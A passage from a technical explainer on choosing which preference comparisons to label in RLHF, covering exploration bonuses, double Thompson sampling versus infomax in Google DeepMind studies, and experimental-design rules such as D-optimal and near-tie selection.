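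Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the judge. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. They warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) later compared XPO with ordinary iterative DPO on two models. XPO's win rate was higher on one (79.7% to 78.4%) and lower on the other (72.4% to 73.1%).

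### When current behaviour is enough

Theory also supports staying on-policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that on-policy DPO can improve quickly without any bonus, as long as each batch of labels is large enough. Each batch moves the policy a little closer to the target, so the policy produces good answers more often, which makes the next batch more informative.

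In this model, the total number of labels grows like $C_0 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C_0$ measures how poorly a policy can cover the target when it is as far from the target as the starting policy is. A learner that gets labels only for answers from the starting policy needs about $C_0/\varepsilon^2$ labels. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C_0$ is multiplied by about 4.6 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a simple class of policies.

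This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, because $C_0$, which can be exponentially large for a weak starting policy, also sets the size of the first batch. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier result describes a learner that is unlikely to sample the best answer even once. Their own result applies once a batch is large enough to contain useful information. A policy that writes good answers one time in ten can probably improve from its own samples. With two samples per prompt, a policy that writes them one time in 1,000 may need a great many labels to get started.

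Queries about current behaviour suit tasks that a policy can learn gradually. A robot can learn to walk by first standing, then stumbling, then taking steps, and at each stage some of its attempts are slightly better than the rest. A difficult mathematics problem may not allow gradual progress, because an almost correct solution can be as wrong as any other.

A good start can also be lost during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example in which a policy learns directly from rewards rather than preferences. One answer is excellent, another is nearly as good, and many are worthless. During training, most of the probability of the worthless answers shifts to the second-best answer. Average reward keeps rising, but the chance of the best answer falls to the order of $e^{-1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, where the second-best answer's reward is $3\varepsilon$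 below the best. If the rewards are 1 and 0.997, that is roughly 1 in 2,700. A team tracking only average reward would not notice the best answer disappearing from its candidate pools.

Li and colleagues tested their own exploration bonuses on problems where good answers were rare. They started with 17,000 mathematics prompts and removed about 5,000 that the starting model could solve within two attempts. They then trained the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, which a program had checked. The table gives the share of test problems for which the trained model produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, the same kind of measure as the 1.6% in the chatbot example.

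| Test | DPO | DPO with an exploration bonus (three versions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

On ordinary chat prompts, the same bonuses raised win rates by only about one to three points over DPO. Even on the mathematics prompts, a problem could contribute a training pair only if at least one sampled answer was correct.

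## Google DeepMind's experiments on exploration with language models

An exploration bonus changes what a policy writes. Another way to explore is to have the policy write many answers to each prompt, then choose carefully which two to compare. Two Google DeepMind studies tried this on language models with simulated judges. In the 2024 study, where the language model never changed, double Thompson sampling clearly beat infomax, the rule that picks the pair with the most varied predictions. But the researchers used infomax in the 2026 study, where the language model learned from every batch of labels.

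### Choosing two answers out of 100

Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 answers to each prompt. The prompts were requests for help taken from a public Anthropic dataset. Each round had 32 queries, and the researchers trained the reward model on the labels before the next round.

To measure progress, Google DeepMind had Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the judge estimated how likely that answer was to be preferred to an ordinary one from Nano. This best-of-100 method is a substitute for reinforcement learning that needs less compute and avoids its sensitivity to settings. It also means that the reward model only had to recognise the best of 100 answers from Nano, which never improved.

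The judge was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preferences. It agreed with human labels about 75% of the time. It drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the same query could get different labels. Two labels for the same query matched only 62% of the time on average, about what one would expect if people split 75 to 25 on a typical pair. Labels for near-ties were therefore noisy, as they are with people.

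The study compared four rules:

| Rule | Reward model | How it picks the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Not used | Takes two answers as the language model writes them |
| Boltzmann | One | Draws two of the 100 at random, favouring high scores |
| Infomax | Ensemble of ten | Takes the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference |
| Double Thompson sampling | Ensemble of ten | Takes the favourites of two randomly drawn members |

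The ensemble is a simple kind of epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, $z$, and produces a different plausible set of scores for each value of $z$. Here, $z$ is the index of the ensemble member to use. All ten members are small networks that take Gemini Nano's internal representation of an answer as input. Training pulls each member's weights towards their random starting values, which helps to keep the members different. Larger ensembles improved double Thompson sampling up to about ten members, but hardly at all beyond that.

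Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty was informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half its members put A's chance of beating B at 0.95 and half at 0.05, while an ordinary reward model predicts 0.5. If ten people answer the same query, the ordinary model gives a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, that all of them choose A. The ensemble gives about 30%, because half its members put the probability at about 60% and the other half put it near zero. On real queries, the ensemble and the single model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting groups of labels for repeated queries. This result is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, though they tested whether an ensemble disagrees most where its predictions are worst, which is a different question.

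### Infomax fades and Boltzmann selection gets stuck

Double Thompson sampling finished well ahead of the other three rules on average over five runs. It needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

All of the learning curves flattened out, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward models. When a curve is nearly flat, even a small lead in win rate corresponds to a large saving in labels. The learners also discarded all but the latest 3,200 labels as they trained. A passive learner that kept all 30,000 might have done better, which would make the saving smaller.

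Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The suggested reason is that it selects pairs that give information about scores, whether or not that information helps to find the best answers. In the wine stain example, suppose the ensemble members' estimates of A's chance against B are split between 0.5 and 0.7, while those of C's chance against D are split between 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is 0.01 for A and B but 0.04 for C and D, so infomax selects C and D, even though best-of-100 selection would never return either. At the start, when the reward model has learned almost nothing, a label on any pair is likely to improve its scoring of good answers too. Later, much of the remaining uncertainty may be about answers that the model already rates as poor.

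Boltzmann selection has the opposite weakness. It chooses answer $n$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{r_n/\tau}$$

where $r_n$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the temperature (not the $\tau$ that penalises drift in DPO). It then draws a second answer in the same way from the rest. A very high temperature makes every answer equally likely, as in passive sampling. With the wine stain scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −1.0, a temperature of 1 would show A and B together 64% of the time. A temperature of 0.1 would show them practically every time.

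Low temperatures worked best in the experiments, but they make the reward model's mistakes hard to correct. If C is the best answer but the reward model has underrated it, a temperature of 0.1 would put C in about one query in 60,000. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with C more than nine times in ten even if only one of ten ensemble members ranked C first and the other nine ranked A first, because it keeps redrawing until the two answers differ.

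Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked two learners' predictions about the same two answers to one prompt across 40,000 queries. The judge preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time, but both learners went through periods of wrongly favouring the second. The learner that used double Thompson sampling eventually came to favour the first answer, because its range of estimates for how often the judge would prefer that answer still extended above 50%. The learner that used Boltzmann selection still favoured the second answer at the end.

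The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither learner had queried this pair of answers. Their predictions changed because of labels on answers to other prompts. A narrow choice of queries can therefore leave mistakes uncorrected on other prompts too. But this is only one example, and choosing the wrong answer in such a close pair does little harm.

Boltzmann selection was still the best rule they tried that used a single reward model. Always taking the top-scored answer and drawing only the second at random did no better. They conclude that double Thompson sampling did better because it had estimates of uncertainty. Infomax also had these estimates but performed poorly, which shows that how a rule uses them matters too.

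### Updating the policy after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model as well. They started with a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, which had already learned to follow instructions from examples but not from preferences. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. The judge was again a reward model with random labels, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study compared four ways of collecting labels and training on them:

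| Method | Answers the judge compares | When the policy changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Random pairs from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the most recently trained policy | Every 25,600 labels, with training from scratch |
| Online | A random two of 16 answers from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The pair with the largest variance among 16 answers from the current policy | After every 64 labels |

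Offline collection is the simplest to organise, because a contractor can label everything in one go. But the labels are no longer on-policy once training begins. Periodic collection reduces this problem but requires training a new reward model and policy each time. The online method avoids starting over by adjusting the existing reward model and policy a little after each batch.

In the online methods, the reward model learns from the label, and the policy learns from more than the pair the judge saw. For each of the 64 prompts, the policy also trains on the highest-scored and lowest-scored of its 16 answers. It then writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts and trains on pairs of those, without labels. A selection rule can therefore choose pairs purely for what they teach the reward model, because the policy gets clear examples of good and bad answers from elsewhere. In DPO, the labelled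 pair has to serve both purposes.

Each answer $Y$ in a training pair $(Y, Y')$ becomes more or less likely according to the signal

$$P(Y \text{ beats } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where the reward model supplies the probability and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If the model gives $Y$ a chance of 0.8, the signals for the two answers are +0.3 and −0.3 before adding $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, they become +0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues call this an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the online method improved for a while and then collapsed. They could avoid the collapse by stopping early or learning more slowly, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

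The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each member combines a small, fixed random network with a second network trained on the labels. The random network gives each member different, arbitrary predictions about unfamiliar answers, and the trained network corrects them where labels exist. For each prompt, the method calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for each of the 120 possible pairs of answers and shows the judge the pair with the highest variance.

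In one example, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would mostly reflect the judge's preference in wording, whereas the second pair contains two different answers.

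The researchers generated this example with an untrained ensemble, so its members' disagreement couldn't have come from labels. Random networks tend to give similar scores to answers with similar internal representations, and their predictions vary more when the representations differ. Early in training, the rule therefore probably works largely by choosing dissimilar answers. It can start to target real gaps in what the reward model has learned only after the model has trained on some labels.

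### How much of the saving comes from selection?

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction cannot be attributed to the selection rule alone, because the offline method lacks both online updates and careful selection.

The online method with random pairs can be compared with offline training to estimate the effect of online updating, and with the information-directed method to estimate the effect of selection. The second comparison isolates the effect of selection fairly well. The information-directed method also uses a larger network to produce its scores, but the same change didn't improve the other methods. The first comparison combines several differences, including fresh answers, frequent updates and the nudge.

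Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved results substantially further. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates for all four methods but give a numerical saving only for the full method, so there is no published figure for how much of the tenfold saving came from each step. A newsletter review of the study, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, likewise concludes that online and periodic training helped but did not match the full method.

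The periodic method produces its first new policy after 25,600 labels and is the same as offline training until then, so it can't help break down the saving at 20,000 labels.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much selection helps by itself, because it compares careful selection with random pairs when both learners are online. (This team is different from Liu, Shi and Sun, who wrote the survey.) Its method, SEA, uses Thompson sampling to choose one answer, then pairs it with the answer for which the ensemble's predictions vary most. In experiments training models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO with random pairs.

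If selection had a similar effect in the DeepMind study, online updating would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is only a guess, because the models, tasks and training methods differ. SEA also trains the policy on some pairs that the ensemble labels, so not all of its advantage comes from choosing better queries.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, later reran SEA on three models with prompts on general topics and found smaller but fairly consistent gains. They also tested their own extension, which uses the same rule to choose pairs but asks the judge only about prompts where the ensemble disagrees over which answer is best. The ensemble supplies the labels for the other prompts. The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with the number of judge labels in brackets.

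| Model | Before training | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA | AERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA without doing worse on any of the models. In a test on the smallest model, sending the same proportion of prompts to the judge but choosing them at random gave lower win rates. This suggests that developers can use fewer labels by choosing the right prompts as well as the right pairs, an extension that Asghari and colleagues leave for future work. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model and the final scores for online DPO each come from a single run.

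### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. They extrapolated this thousandfold saving from experiments with 200,000 training prompts and one label per prompt, which meant extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they collected.

They fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the formula

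$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for the method. A larger $b$ means faster improvement. If two methods follow such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed labels grows like $n^s$, where $s$ is the ratio of their values of $b$. The tenfold saving at about 20,000 labels and the thousandfold saving at 1 million together imply that $s$ is about 2.2.

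Small errors in the fitted curves would change the prediction a lot. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at 1 million labels, while a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold.

The formula also assumes that every method keeps improving until it beats the starting policy every time. The 2024 curves flattened, though those reward models were much smaller and the language model was fixed. If the information-directed method levelled off before reaching 1 million labels, the saving would be smaller than predicted. If offline training levelled off first, no number of offline labels would let it catch up, so the multiple would be undefined.

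Even the measured saving depends on a simulated judge, which supplied both the training labels and the final win rates. The policy may therefore have learned some of the judge's quirks along with more general qualities. The high-variance pairs might also confuse human labellers in ways they don't confuse the judge.

The method is also impractical when labels arrive slowly. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 312 rounds, which would take six years if a contractor delivered one round a week. The method suits a simulated judge or a group of people who can answer within minutes. Developers who receive labels in large weekly batches would lose some of the benefit of updating online.

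### Why infomax lost in 2024 and was the choice in 2026

Dwaracherla, Asghari and Van Roy worked on both studies, so they knew that double Thompson sampling had beaten infomax. The 2026 study's justification for its rule is that the variance measures how informative a label will be, but this was equally true in 2024. The study didn't test double Thompson sampling, so its results don't show whether infomax had become the better rule or just did well enough.

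One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that an improving policy already supplies good candidates. In 2024, the pool of 100 answers did not improve over 40,000 queries, so the selection rule had to direct labels towards good answers. Double Thompson sampling did this, but infomax didn't. In 2026, training made poor answers rarer, so avoiding them mattered less. Infomax could choose the most informative pair from 16 answers that were increasingly worth comparing.

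The experiments also used the reward model differently. In 2024, it only had to pick the best of 100 answers, so exactly how bad the others were didn't matter. In 2026, the policy trained on both the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers, so the reward model had to be accurate about both, and a label comparing two poor answers was more likely to be useful.

Better estimates of uncertainty may have helped too. If an ensemble's predictions for a pair were independent draws from a normal distribution, the measured variance would typically be off by about 47% with ten members and 14% with 100. Infomax also searched 4,950 pairs for the highest variance in 2024, compared with 120 in 2026. With so many pairs and so few members, it was more likely to choose a pair whose measured variance was high by chance. Double Thompson sampling is less prone to this error because it doesn't search for the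 pair with the highest variance.

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared three rules while training the policy online. They looked separately at the quality of the answers shown during training and the quality of the trained policy:

| Rule | Answers shown during training | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Largest variance of any pair | Worst | Second |
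| Thompson sampling for one answer, largest variance for the other | Between the two | Best |

Double Thompson sampling led to a worse policy than the rule based on variance alone, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. Liu and colleagues offer two reasons: uncertain pairs provide more informative labels, and DPO learns little from two answers of similarly high quality. Only the first clearly applies to the 2026 study, where the policy got its examples of good and bad answers separately.

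Google DeepMind also tested a version of the 2024 set-up, with active selection and a fixed language model. Once the reward model had learned what it could, performance stopped improving because the fixed language model could not produce better answers. Methods that also trained the language model continued to improve.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s tests on a fixed pool of answers from 30 models, a version of infomax produced more accurate reward models than double Thompson sampling did, but DPO gained little from the pairs either rule chose. This fits the idea that infomax is good at teaching a reward model about answers in general, but it doesn't show that an improving policy makes the difference. Testing that directly would require running both rules in the 2026 system, once with a fixed policy and once with a policy that learns.

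## Near-ties and the statistics of experimental design

Infomax and information gain both need an ensemble, or some other way to represent many plausible reward models. An older method from the statistics of experimental design works with a single model. Before taking any measurements, statisticians calculate how much each possible measurement would reduce the error in their estimates. Researchers have applied this method to preference labels and arrived at two recommendations that seem to conflict. One is to compare options that differ moderately in quality, and the other is to compare near-ties.

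### What one label is worth

In the simplest case, the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight $w$, which the learner has to estimate. If two options differ by $x$ on that feature, their scores differ by $wx$, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the better one a chance of $p = \sigma(wx)$ of winning. The Fisher information that the label provides about $w$ is

$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when people would split evenly and close to 0 when nearly everyone would choose the same option. The factor $x^2$ appears because an error in $w$ changes the predicted gap more when the options are further apart. Information from separate labels adds up, and with enough labels the variance of the estimate is about 1 divided by the total information.

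Here are four pairs when the true weight is 1:

| Difference in the feature | Chance that the better option wins | Fisher information | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 600 |

The first pair has the least predictable label and is by far the least informative. People would choose the better option between 52% and 53% of the time whether the weight is 0.9 or 1.1, so it takes a huge number of labels to tell which weight is right. The information peaks at a difference of 2.4, where the figures would be 90% and 93%, which are much easier to tell apart. With a difference of 5, people would almost always choose the better option with either weight.

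This agrees with the approximate formula for information gain in the section on Atari. If the learner's remaining uncertainty about $w$ has a small variance $s^2$, that formula becomes $s^2/(2 \ln 2)$ times the Fisher information, so the two measures rank these pairs in the same order.

The peak depends on the weight, which is unknown, so the learner has to use its current estimate. If that estimate is 1 when the true weight is 2, the learner will choose pairs that differ by 2.4 and get 0.05 units of information from each label. Pairs that differ by 1.2 would have provided 0.11.

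### Several features at once

A reward model built on a language model has thousands of features. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues give 4,096 as the number for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference between two answers is then a list of numbers, $z$, and the information from all the labels forms a matrix:

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

When scores depend on several features, a near-tie can be very informative, because two answers with equal scores can differ greatly. One may be much clearer and the other much safer, so the differences cancel out. A label on that pair helps show how people weigh clarity against safety. By contrast, the pair in the table that differed by 0.1 was nearly identical as well as nearly tied.

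There are several ways to turn the matrix into a selection rule. A D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs that makes its determinant as large as possible:

$$\max\ \det M$$

This shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. A G-optimal design is concerned with predictions instead. The variance of the predicted gap for a pair $z$ is $z^\top M^{-1} z$, and the design makes the largest of these variances as small as possible:

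$$\min\ \max_z\ z^\top M^{-1} z$$

Suppose a reward model has two features, the use of bullet points and the amount of safety advice. The estimated weight on bullet points is 0.05, and the labels so far provide 100 units of information about it. The estimated weight on safety advice is 2, and the labels provide 4 units of information about it. The standard errors are therefore 0.1 and 0.5. One candidate pair differs by 1 in bullet points only, and another differs by 1 in safety advice only.

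The determinant is now 100 × 4 = 400. A label on the bullet-point pair would add 0.25 to the 100 and raise the determinant to 401, while a label on the safety pair would add 0.10 to the 4 and raise it to 410. D-optimal design therefore chooses the safety pair. G-optimal design also chooses it, because the predicted gap for that pair has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the bullet-point pair.

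### Evidence for moderate gaps

The advice to choose moderately different pairs comes from Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*. They argue that a good set of comparisons should cover a wide range of features and avoid pairs whose outcome is obvious. A chess match between a world champion and a beginner, for example, reveals little about how good either player is.

Their reward model is a small neural network that takes a language model's representation of an answer as input. They treat the outputs of its last hidden layer as fixed features and use the current model's predictions for $p$. There are too many possible batches to check them all, so they start with every candidate pair included, calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. Each copy of a repeated pair has a smaller effect when the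 other copies are included, which partly protects against the repeated questions that Clarke found in batches.

The experiments used answers from three language models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. At each step, a rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and existing reward models labelled them. Shen and colleagues measured how well the trained model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and the quality of the answer it ranked highest.

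They compared eight methods. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also takes account of earlier labels, did best and varied least between runs. Three of the others are useful for judging the advice about moderate gaps:

| Rule | What it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy | Pairs with predictions closest to 50:50 |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted gap |
| Determinant without $p(1-p)$ | Varied features, however one-sided the outcome |

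All three did worse than D-optimal design. The last differs from D-optimal design only in omitting the label's variance, so comparing the two is the closest to a direct test of whether avoiding obvious outcomes helps. However, these results come from simulated judges.

Shen and colleagues also let the selection rules pair answers to different prompts. Every rule improved, and the entropy rule improved the most. This may be because near-ties among answers to the same prompt are often near-duplicates, whereas answers to different prompts can have similar scores and very different features.

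### A prompt that random sampling misses

Researchers can also use experimental design to choose which prompts to ask about. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a serious error uncorrected when labels are scarce.

Their example has $N$ prompts with two answers each. On all but one of the prompts, the answers differ in the same way. On the odd one out, the difference points in another direction:

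$$z_{\text{usual}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The true weights are $\alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$, so the first answer is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A learner trained only on the usual prompts, with the expected label each time, puts all the weight on the first feature. It then predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the odd prompt and chooses the wrong answer.

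With $T$ labels and $N$ prompts, the probability of this is at least $1 - 2T/N$. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that is at least 98%, and the construction makes the wrong answer worse by about 9.2 points.

Das and colleagues propose a rule that would avoid this mistake. It picks the prompt and pair of answers whose predicted gap has the largest variance, much as a G-optimal design would. In the example, it would select the odd prompt by the second query at the latest, because after a label on any usual prompt, the odd direction is more uncertain than the usual ones. They prove that the shortfall of the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

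The result is weaker than it may sound, because it measures the shortfall on the worst prompt. The average shortfall over all 10,000 prompts would be less than 0.001 points. Random sampling would probably find the unusual prompt if there were many more labels than prompts, or if a tenth of the prompts were like it. The theorem is relevant when rare prompts matter a great deal, as prompts about medical emergencies might.

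Das and colleagues also tested a simplified version that chooses labels in batches. It led to better policies than random sampling did, both with GPT-2 on film reviews and with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dataset.

### Getting every winner right

The advice to ask about near-ties comes from Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, since retitled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They object that a reward model could satisfy Das and colleagues' measure by finding the best answer to each prompt, even if it ranks the third best above the second. They aim instead to predict the right winner for every pair in a fixed pool.

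For this purpose, the learner only has to determine whether each gap is above or below zero, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of every gap. In the example with two features, the predicted gap for the safety pair is 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 3, so the winner is clear even though the interval is wide. For the bullet-point pair, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so the winner is still in doubt. D-optimal and G-optimal designs both choose the safety pair, whereas Zhao and Jun would choose the bullet-point pair.

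Their objective builds this into the G-optimal design. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that go to pair $z$, let $M_\lambda$ be the average information per label, and let $\theta$ be the true weights. The ideal shares solve

$$\min_\lambda\ \max_z\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top M_\lambda^{-1} z}}{|z^\top \theta|}$$

The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the predicted gap, and the denominator is the margin, the size of the true gap. To reach the same ratio, a pair with a margin of 0.1 needs a standard error ten times smaller than a pair with a margin of 1, and therefore a hundred times as much information.

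The true margins are unknown, so the full algorithm estimates them in rounds:

1. It collects a first set of labels with a G-optimal design.
2. It calculates how to share out the next labels so as to improve the predictions for the pairs still in doubt.
3. After collecting them, it drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold halves each round, and the algorithm returns to step 2 until no pairs are left.
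4. It asks for a second label on every comparison made in steps 2 and 3, and fits the final reward model to these new labels alone.

The last step collects fresh labels for the completed list of comparisons, which doubles the number of labels needed for the main rounds. This is necessary because the formula for the confidence intervals assumes that earlier answers did not influence which pairs were chosen. The fresh labels satisfy that assumption because they are collected after all the pairs have been chosen.

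### What the guarantee covers

With high probability, the algorithm predicts every winner correctly. The main term in its bound on the number of labels is the square of the minimised ratio above, which Zhao and Jun call $\rho^*$. This term is smaller for easy pools than for hard ones, whereas the earlier guarantees cover only the worst case.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any equally reliable method would need. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is within a factor of $1/(8\kappa)$ of that limit, where $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ in the pool, so the algorithm is close to optimal when no pair is too one-sided. The factor is about 1.2 if no margin exceeds 2, but 19 if margins go up to 5.

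The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels, known features, and no exactly tied pairs, since no number of labels could settle a tie. It also assumes that the learner knows in advance how one-sided the most obvious pair could be. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, by the proof's formula, the first step alone requires more than 3 million labels.

### The greedy version

Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler rule that does without these calculations. At each step, it picks the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero:

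$$\max_z\ \big\{\,D(z) - |\hat{g}(z)|\,\big\}$$

Here $\hat{g}(z)$ is the estimated gap and $D(z)$ is the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval. The bullet-point pair scores 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 and the safety pair scores 1 − 2 = −1. The first term measures uncertainty, much as Das and colleagues do, and the second favours near-ties.

The rule has no general guarantee, but Zhao and Jun analyse one case in which it has a large advantage. There are $d$ pairs, each differing in its own feature. All but one have a margin of 1, and the last has a small margin $\epsilon$. Choosing by variance alone spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs once their winners are clear. Up to constants and logarithms, the totals are

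$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad d + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

With 100 pairs and a margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. It predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than five other methods:

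| Method | How it chooses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | At random | Less accurate than the greedy rule |
| Uncertainty sampling | Smallest estimated gap | Slow at first, then nearly as good as the greedy rule |
| Selective sampling | First pair it comes to whose winner is still in doubt | Less accurate than the greedy rule |
| Das and colleagues' rule | Largest variance of the predicted gap | Less accurate than the greedy rule |
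| D-optimal design | Largest determinant | Good at first, then stopped improving |

This pattern makes sense if the learner first needs to cover a wide range of features and later needs to settle close cases. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design is weak later on because it ignores the labels, but their formula for it uses the current estimates to calculate $p(1-p)$.

They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers from a Qwen model to each of 1,000 new prompts. They judged the choices using two larger reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The greedy rule led to better choices than all five alternatives at three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals for the improvements included zero.

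A third test ran the full algorithm on artificial data, with 60 easy pairs (margins of 0.61 to 1.00) and 40 hard ones (about 0.045 to 0.09). Zhao and Jun scored each method by the number of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty. Their algorithm did best after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It used its labels on the hard pairs, which all differed in the same direction, and learned little about the rest, so asking only about the closest pairs is not enough.

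The tested algorithm differed from the one with the guarantee. It used 75 labels for the first step instead of millions, and reused earlier labels instead of collecting a second set.

### Near-ties or moderate gaps?

The two pieces of advice serve different goals. Shen and colleagues want accurate weights so that the reward model can score new answers well. A label on the safety pair helps them because the weight on safety could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Zhao and Jun want the right winner for each pair, and every weight in that range gives the same winner.

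But even with their goal, the closest pair isn't necessarily the best one to label. When there is only one feature, the margin and its standard error are both proportional to $x$, so $x$ cancels out of their ratio and the goal becomes estimating the weight as accurately as possible. The sign of the weight determines which option is preferred in every near-tie. Their objective therefore gives every label to the pair that differs by 2.4, the same choice that maximizes Fisher information.

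The same applies to the bullet points. If another pair differs by 10 bullet points instead of 1, its expected score gap is still only 0.5, but a label on it provides about 94 times as much information about the doubtful weight. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would also select this pair. The most useful pairs for settling near-ties differ a lot in the features in doubt and have a score gap that is not too large.

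How much a wrong prediction matters also depends on the goal. If a chatbot picks the worse of two answers with a margin of 0.09, the user loses almost nothing, yet Zhao and Jun's goal counts this as a full error. The robot studies found that people also have trouble judging such pairs. Asking about near-ties makes most sense when a complete and correct ranking is valuable in itself. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the chatbot trained with it.

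### Asking only when the model is unsure

A learner can also decide, as each pair arrives, whether it is worth labeling. Ji, He and Gu (2024) develop theoretical and practical versions of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

In the theoretical version, the learner receives a prompt, draws one answer at random and chooses another that might be much better. It then measures how uncertain the predicted gap between them is, given the feature differences in the pairs already labeled. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, it shows the two answers without requesting a label. Otherwise it replaces the second answer with one drawn from its current policy, requests a label for which of the two is better, and updates the policy.

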